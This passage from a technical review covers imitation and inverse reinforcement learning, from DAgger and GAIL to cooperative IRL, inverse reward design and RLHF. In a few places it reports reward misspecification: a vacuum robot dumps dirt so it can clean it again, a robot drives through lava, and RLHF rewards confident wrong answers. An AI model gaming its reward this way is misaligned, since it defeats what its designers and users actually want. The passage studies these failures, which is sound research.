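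One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn means a fall. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learned policy was a linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel image. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

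Both learners were linear, so the experiments don't show how much a larger network would have gained from the extra expert laps. DAgger also needs an expert to stay available during training to label the situations the learner gets into. Fifteen rounds of kart racing took about 15,000 labels.

### Why IRL resists drift, and what it pays

IRL can correct drift without further help from the expert by comparing the expert's behaviour with the states the learner reaches. If the learner drifts towards the kerb, it spends more time there than the expert does, so the next update lowers the reward near the kerb. The learner then trains a new policy to maximise the total reward of a whole run, which lets it practise steering back and rewards it for doing so. Ho and Ermon conclude that compounding error "is not an issue" for IRL, since the learned reward ranks entire runs instead of fitting single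 decisions.

The price is that, without known dynamics, the learner has to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem by trial and error after every reward update.

Ren and colleagues give an extreme example in which a learner makes a series of two-way choices and only one of the possible endings carries a reward. With 20 choices there are over a million endings, and the learner may have to try most of them to find the right one. When the reward moves to a different ending, the search starts again. The demonstrations show which choices the expert made, but a standard reinforcement learner does not use them in its search.

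### Guided cost learning

The older IRL algorithms also relied on hand-chosen features and on sums over every state, which are impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, kept the maximum-entropy model but used a neural network to compute the reward. The difficult quantity in that model is $Z$, the sum of $e^{r(\tau)}$ over all possible runs $\tau$. The algorithm estimates it from $N$ runs of the robot's current policy:

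$$Z \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the policy produces run $\tau_j$. Dividing by it corrects for how often the policy produces each run, so a run that is twice as likely gets half the weight. The algorithm raises the network's reward for the demonstrations and lowers it for the weighted sample runs. It then improves the policy under the new reward, collects new runs and repeats. As the policy improves, the samples include more high-reward runs, which contribute most to $Z$.

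Guided cost learning returns both a reward and a policy. According to Ho and Ermon, it needs relatively few trials because it fits a model of the dynamics as it goes. But the model is a linear approximation for each time step, and the method depends on these approximations being accurate.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), came out the same year and does not infer a reward. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Ho and Ermon proved that if maximum-causal-entropy IRL may choose any reward, and a reinforcement learner then optimises that reward, the final policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly.

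An exact match would be a bad target with only a few demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. GAIL instead reduces a smoother measure of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the help of a neural-network classifier called the *discriminator*. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. The objective is

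$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log (1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H_c(\pi),$$

where $H_c$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these pairs from the expert's more accurately.
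3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. GAIL uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one step.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is $D = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$. If the learner takes an action three times as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert takes it three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, so the learner will take it more often. Once the two match, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action.

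A constant reward contains no information about what the expert wanted. GAIL therefore returns only a policy, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not fully count it as IRL. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also puts GAIL and its descendants in a separate category from IRL, though many papers on these algorithms call both "IRL".

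### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, tried to get a reusable reward out of the same kind of training. It gives the discriminator a fixed form. The estimated probability that a pair came from the *expert* is

$$\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and a neural network computes $f$. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5, which requires $f = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. That is the reward that merely stores the expert's policy, and it is useless in a new environment.

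AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the part of $f$ that depends on the original dynamics. The user keeps $g(s)$ as the reward and discards $h$. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that a reward that depends only on the state is less ambiguous, because shaping generally makes a reward depend on what happens next. A state-only reward is a poor fit when the expert cares about actions, such as when a driver dislikes hard braking.

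### GAIL against behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with BC on nine simulated control tasks, using networks of the same size for both methods. They trained each expert with TRPO on the task's true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores on six of the tasks and the number of simulator steps used to train GAIL.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert | GAIL's practice steps |
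|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole) | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher (point an arm at a target) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 | 10 million |
| | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Walker (walk on two legs) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 | 25 million |
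| | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 | 25 million |
| Ant (walk on four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid (walk with a full body) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 | 75 million |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than BC on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, its policy from 4 demonstrations beat BC's policy from 25. GAIL therefore saved at least 21 demonstrations, or about 1,050 recorded decisions, but it needed 25 million practice steps, up to 24,000 for each decision saved. This exchange is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real robot. At ten decisions per second, the rate of Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the 75 million steps for Humanoid would take 87 days nonstop.

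GAIL spared the designer from writing a reward, but Ho and Ermon say it needed about as much trial and error as TRPO did to train the expert from the true reward.

Ho and Ermon gave the same number of steps to neural-network versions of two older apprenticeship methods, which assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. On Ant, both did worse than choosing actions at random, so practice alone doesn't explain the scores. The discriminator can represent much more complicated differences between learner and expert, which seems to have been essential on this task.

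BC was the better method on Reacher, where it needed no practice. Its results elsewhere look erratic. On Walker it scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason for its low scores. For the walking and running tasks, each score apparently comes from a single trained policy, and another run might have given quite different numbers.

### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two

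Later researchers tried to reduce the amount of practice. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the contest between policy and discriminator. In the maximum-entropy model, the function $Q(s,a)$ determines the soft-optimal policy, and the soft Bellman equations can be turned round to give the reward as well:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $V$ is the soft value, which $Q$ also determines. IQ-Learn therefore trains a single network for $Q$. Its objective is

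$$\max_Q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions. The second lowers the value that a soft-optimal agent could achieve from the starting state $s_0$, so assigning high values to every action does not improve the objective. The function $\varphi$ discourages extreme rewards, for instance with $\varphi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$ for some constant $\alpha$. If $Q$ can be any function, every local maximum of the objective is a global maximum.

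On a version of Humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 from one demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations and about 300,000 practice steps on Atari video games, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. Ordinary reinforcement learners with the true reward took more than a million steps. A version of IQ-Learn that took no practice steps matched the expert on Acrobot, a simple swinging task, from one demonstration.

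IQ-Learn returns a policy and, indirectly, a reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one in the original environment. But the formula for the reward subtracts the expected value of the next state, which depends on the dynamics, and Garg and colleagues list this dependence as an obstacle to reusing the reward in other environments.

Other groups got weaker results with IQ-Learn. Ren and colleagues ran it in environments that sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one, and on some tasks it did worse than BC. They suspect that $Q$ has trouble representing the added randomness. Chen and colleagues gave IQ-Learn one demonstration on a newer version of Humanoid, and it reached 34% of the expert's score, compared with 98% in the original paper.

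### Hybrid IRL: practising near the expert

The two-way-choice example suggests another way to reduce exploration. The learner's task is to imitate the expert, so it gains little from exploring places the expert never went. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* had already proposed starting the learner from states in the demonstrations. That works in a simulator, but nobody can put a real car into an arbitrary state at full speed.

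Ren and colleagues looked for a method without such resets. They first proved that the learner only has to do about as well as the expert, averaged over all the rewards the algorithm proposes, rather than find the best policy for each one. The algorithm picks those rewards to expose differences between the learner and the expert, so a learner that does about as well as the expert on average under them can't do much worse under the true reward.

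They then built two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the learner's runs and the expert's, so the training data includes high-reward behaviour from the start. HyPER also uses the mixture to fit a model of the environment's dynamics. It then trains the policy inside the model, where runs can start from any of the expert's states, and uses the real environment only to test the policy and correct the model.

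On four walking and hopping tasks, both algorithms approached the expert's score faster than the other IRL methods, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPE used a million practice steps and HyPER used 150,000, while GAIL had used 25 to 75 million on similar tasks in 2016. Some of the improvement came from better reinforcement learning in general. Ren and colleagues' baseline kept GAIL's basic approach but used a newer policy optimiser, a different loss and more stable discriminator training. On Humanoid, it did far better than the original GAIL after a million steps.

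Ren and colleagues also gave their learners much more expert data than GAIL had. Their 64 demonstrations contained 64,000 recorded steps in total, whereas GAIL's 4 demonstrations of HalfCheetah contained about 200. With that much data, BC can match the expert on these benchmarks without any practice, so Ren and colleagues added the random actions to make the tasks harder. With only 5 demonstrations, HyPE still learned faster than the other IRL methods that fit no model of the dynamics. HyPER, which had needed the least practice, depended most on having many demonstrations. It did badly with 5, probably because they weren't enough to fit a good model of the dynamics.

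In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze. BC had some success, while all the older IRL methods scored zero. HyPE improved on them but beat BC only with resets in the real environment. HyPER beat BC without such resets, and it needed about a tenth as much practice to match BC as HyPE with resets did.

### Stabilising the reward

Another problem with adversarial training, besides the amount of practice it requires, is that the reward the learner is optimizing keeps changing in response to its policy. Ren and colleagues found that during the first 100,000 steps, the discriminator kept detecting new differences between learner and expert, which drove the gap in their rewards back up.

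More recent methods avoid adversarial training. They choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable under a soft-optimal policy, alternating small improvements to the policy and the reward. They optimize the same objective as the older maximum-entropy methods, but they use neural networks and don't fully re-optimize the policy after each change to the reward. Chen and colleagues show that several methods from the previous few years, including IQ-Learn, are versions of this approach.

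A reward step that is too large can still make the expert's actions *less* probable. Chen and colleagues' trust region reward optimisation is meant to rule this out. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability of the expert's actions when the reward network has parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be an approximation that keeps the current policy fixed. They prove that

$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\,\varepsilon(\theta),$$

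where $\varepsilon(\theta)$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair and $C$ is a constant. The two sides are equal at the current parameters. If each step picks the $\theta$ that maximises the right-hand side, $\ell$ can never fall, provided that the learner computes the exact optimal policy for every reward.

The guarantee is nearly empty. Changing each reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by no more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but by their formula $C$ is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gain is at most $200\varepsilon$ and the penalty at least $40{,}000\varepsilon$. The right-hand side is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change, so maximising it keeps $\ell$ from falling only by leaving the reward as it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often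 too large to be practical. Their working algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces it with a much smaller, adjustable penalty. This gives up the guarantee, so the case for PIRO rests on its experiments.

Each method received a single demonstration per task. ML-IRL, an earlier method, also maximises the probability of the expert's actions but does not penalise large reward changes.

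| Task | BC | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | HyPE | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 2,801 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 418 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 718 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 1,479 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 2,594 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| HalfCheetah | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 6,473 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |

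PIRO matched or beat the expert on four of the five tasks, while BC fell far short with so little data. But ML-IRL was already close to the expert, so most of the improvement over GAIL came from dropping adversarial training, and the penalty added less. AIRL scored so low that some of the older methods may have needed more careful tuning. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because new methods in this literature tend to beat their predecessors in their own papers and then do worse in the next one, as IQ-Learn did.

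PIRO learns both an explicit reward and a policy. When Chen and colleagues added wind to a simulated lunar lander, the learned reward still produced mostly successful landings. PIRO has not solved harder tasks, such as turning a pen with a robot hand, where it scored 254 with 10 demonstrations, compared with 44 for BC and 1,063 for the expert. It also needs new runs of its current policy, which Chen and colleagues say could limit its use where such runs are expensive.

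The most direct way to avoid trial and error is to learn only from fixed recordings. Of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail, only five are classed as IRL, and all four of those published since 2022 learn this way. The learner cannot find out what happens in states that the recordings don't cover. Some of these offline methods fit a model of the dynamics and, as Chen and colleagues describe, update the policy or the reward cautiously where the data are sparse.

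## 2016–2026: Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

The algorithms that needed fewer demonstrations mostly learned from near-optimal simulated experts. From 2016, researchers at Berkeley proposed a more ambitious use of IRL, in which a machine works out what people want and helps them get it, without anyone writing the goal down. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trace the worry about giving machines the wrong goal to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people "had better be quite sure" they have put the right purpose into a powerful machine. They give the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

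A machine that learns people's goals by watching them has to account for procrastination, forgetting and misjudgement, but the noisily rational model allows only for random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well might conclude that the student enjoys sleepless nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

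### Cooperative IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in running IRL on people. First, if a person wants coffee every morning, a robot that adopts the person's reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. They proposed instead that the robot should always aim to maximise the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because the learner never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot boils dry.

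They therefore described the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and some parameters $\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values and updates it as it watches the human act. Because the players share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

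In their worked example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are very slightly better:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
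|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | Staples are better | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | Both are about equally good | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert acting alone would make two staples. A human who considers the robot's reaction gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Under the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the lone expert does so only at 0.5. So when a robot runs IRL, the human's best response can violate IRL's assumption that the demonstrator acts as an expert would alone.

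They tested this on a grid with several areas of high reward. A simulated human gave one demonstration, and a robot running maximum-entropy IRL then had to act from a random starting point. The expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration, chosen partly to match the feature totals that the robot would expect from the true reward, also visited a second good area. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching demonstrations did better than expert ones on every measure. So the number of demonstrations a learner needs depends partly on whether the demonstrator is trying to be informative.

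These humans were programs that knew how the robot learned. The theory also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people. They showed that the game reduces to a single-agent decision problem with a hidden state, in which the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about $\theta$, but even that problem is hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, though the solver still needs some model of how the human behaves.

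### Inverse reward design

Designers make mistakes too, usually because they fail to anticipate a situation. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

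They propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The assumption is that she chose weights $\tilde{w}$ that produce good behaviour *in the environment she had in mind*:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights she wants, $\tilde\phi$ for the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ for her skill as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible $w$. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for any reward she might have written. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. One of the paper's approximations reduces the problem to ordinary IRL, as if the robot had seen $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals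 $\tilde\phi$.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava can still drive into it. If it assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward drives straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the highest reward under the worst of the sampled weights.

In the Lavaland experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than the literal one. The cautious approach also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers, if Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It worked less well when her reward used the output of a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

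The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask the designer about such cases. Designers can also supply more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these into one reward that should suit them all.

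### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

Both proposals assume a particular kind of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine can't work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how that person errs.

They split a person into two parts. The reward $R$ is what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ is the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, including every bias and limitation. The observer sees only the result, the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Even if the observer knows the whole policy, any reward at all can explain it, because some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. For a driver who drops back behind a slower car, all of these explanations fit:

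| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's real one | The driver's real one | Drive as the driver would wish |
| The real one, with the reward's sign reversed first | Minus the real one | Drive as badly as possible |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Copy the driver |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Anything except what the driver does |
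| Ignores the reward and always acts like the driver | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |

Watching the driver on different roads doesn't show which row is right, because every row makes the same predictions on every road, though it can resolve some of the older ambiguities about rewards. If a machine has to act without knowing which row is right, then whatever policy it chooses, at least one of the infinitely many rewards in the table makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

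Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for *any* pair that fits. A few extra lines apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. The policy's own program is therefore hardly longer than that of the simplest pair.
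2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three rows of the table. Those rows are therefore among the simplest explanations there are.
3. Two minus signs turn the real pair into the pair with the reversed reward, so these two are about equally simple.

The first two steps show that the useless explanations are close to the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the real explanation is more complicated. Their main reason is that a realistic account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail that isn't in the policy. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to specify how much of each purchase was a mistake, and people disagree about such judgements. The argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since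 someone could invent a language in which the real pair is one character long.

The result matters only if the machine is supposed to do *better* than the person. The third row of the table is behavioural cloning written as a reward, and it works well for copying. Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015, in a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah and colleagues cite for the point that even infinite data leaves other explanations open. A perfect model of a person predicts their mistakes as well as their sensible choices, so making the model more accurate doesn't reveal which choices were mistakes.

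Yet people judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others plausibly want and what counts as sensible, which they didn't get from observation. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed reward. How a person reaches a decision also gives information about their goals. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is acting very confident. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but an observer who could read her reasoning and knew what each part of it meant could tell which one she had.

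### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tried two ways around the impossibility result. The first method learns a model of how the demonstrator plans from tasks whose rewards are given, then keeps that model fixed while it infers the rewards of new tasks. The second is given no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It starts with a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way on every task.

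The experiments used random 14 × 14 grids and 12 simulated demonstrators. One demonstrator was optimal, two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner received each demonstrator's policies on 8,000 grids, and in the known-reward version it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. Each score is the total true reward earned by an agent that acts optimally on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible total.

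| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Neural planner, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Neural planner, learned jointly from an optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Neural planner, learned jointly from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
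| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Joint learning from scratch fails, as the impossibility result predicts, because the learner has no way to determine the sign of the rewards. Learning the planner works better than assuming a fixed one, at least when all the planners are neural networks. But neural planners are inexact, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this only for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best every time. It scored below 50% on four of the six noisy ones. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have done well on those too, but they don't report one.

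The demonstrators were all programs, and few real people could provide 7,000 solved tasks with known goals. The experiment does show that the extra demonstrations would teach the learner about the person, and that they are useful only because someone has told the learner the goal.

A bias can even help the learner infer rewards, if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

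### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Real people don't follow any of the standard models exactly, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise answer for unlimited data. Suppose the learner believes that a person with reward $R$ follows the policy $f(R)$, but the person really follows $g(R)$. The learner observes $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and settles on a reward $\hat{R}$ with $f(\hat{R}) = g(R^*)$. They proved that $\hat{R}$ is always good enough exactly when

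$$g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ is some change to the reward that doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. In other words, the real person has to act just as the imagined person would with an equivalent reward.

How much the learner can get wrong about the person depends on how the learned reward will be used. If it has to rank all policies correctly, only three kinds of change to the reward are harmless: potential shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average, and multiplying by a positive number. The first two don't affect what a noisily rational person does, and the third has the same effect as changing how noisy the person is, so the learner can only be wrong about the noise level. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result for the maximum-causal-entropy model.

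If the learner needs only the best policy, the noisily rational model works as long as the person picks the best action in each state more often than any other. The exact frequencies don't matter. A model that assumes perfect optimality allows no deviation from the best action, even when the learner needs only the best policy.

None of the standard models works reliably with the wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with $\gamma = 0.5$ takes 10 points now instead of 15 on the next step, because the later 15 are worth only 7.5 to them now. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ and good planning must conclude that the later reward is at most 11.1 points. More choices of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

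These conditions count even the smallest error as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured how far off the inferred reward can be. They argue that the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, which Hong and colleagues used in 2022, is misleading. A reward and its double are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Their own measure first removes the effects of shaping and scale, then gives a distance from 0, for identical rankings, to 1.

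By that measure, they found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Under a noisily rational model, someone who picks the better of two options 51% of the time has a very slight preference for it. If some habit lowers the figure to 49%, the inferred preference reverses and the error jumps from 0 to 1. This is a worst case. For someone who picks the better option 95% of the time, a habit would have to change nearly half of all choices to reverse the inferred preference. The theorems show that a nearly correct model of people doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, but they don't establish how often real people's behavior leads to such large errors.

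### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling mistakes altogether. They ask only for an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses. If demonstrator $k$ follows policy $\pi_k$ and loses at most $\epsilon_k$, the true reward $r$ must satisfy

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k.$$

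Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy every limit. With $\epsilon_k = 0$, the remaining set is the feasible reward set from 2000. Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set and can shrink it to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody demonstrated that policy. Because a constant reward always satisfies every limit, the method picks the reward in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of some poor baseline policy.

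They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal, ignored the rest, and provided 100 runs. They measured how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 ignored any given portal.

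A test with a small language model had the same structure. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made errors with the others. With all five demonstrators, the learned score ranked a correct answer above one with at most one wrong step in 75% of cases. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The limits $\epsilon_k$ are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because nobody can infer them from the behaviour alone. If a limit is too strict, it may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which requires another way to judge performance.

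### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

For some tasks, people can't give a good demonstration but can recognise a good result. Ranked-demonstration methods ask people which of several imperfect runs is better, then fit a reward that agrees with the ranking. The learner may then do better than the best run it saw. Developers of language models adopted the same idea under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text. It then imitates answers written by people, which is behavioural cloning. Finally, people judge the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning uses a reward based on those judgements to train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly.

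The standard way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, A's reward is higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Judging two answers is usually quicker than demonstrating a good one. Comparisons also cover the model's own behaviour, including errors that no expert would demonstrate. Because each comparison is a single choice between two finished answers, fitting the reward is ordinary supervised learning, without the repeated planning that IRL needs.

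The formula applies the same noisily rational model to judging instead of acting, so it has the same difficulties. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 80% of the time, the wrong answer gets a reward 1.39 higher. A judge who wants good answers and picks them produces the same data as one who wants bad answers but always picks the opposite of what they want. Comparisons remove one source of error because judges don't have to be skilled at the task or plan ahead, but the designer still has to assume that the judges' choices reflect what they want.

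### AssistanceZero

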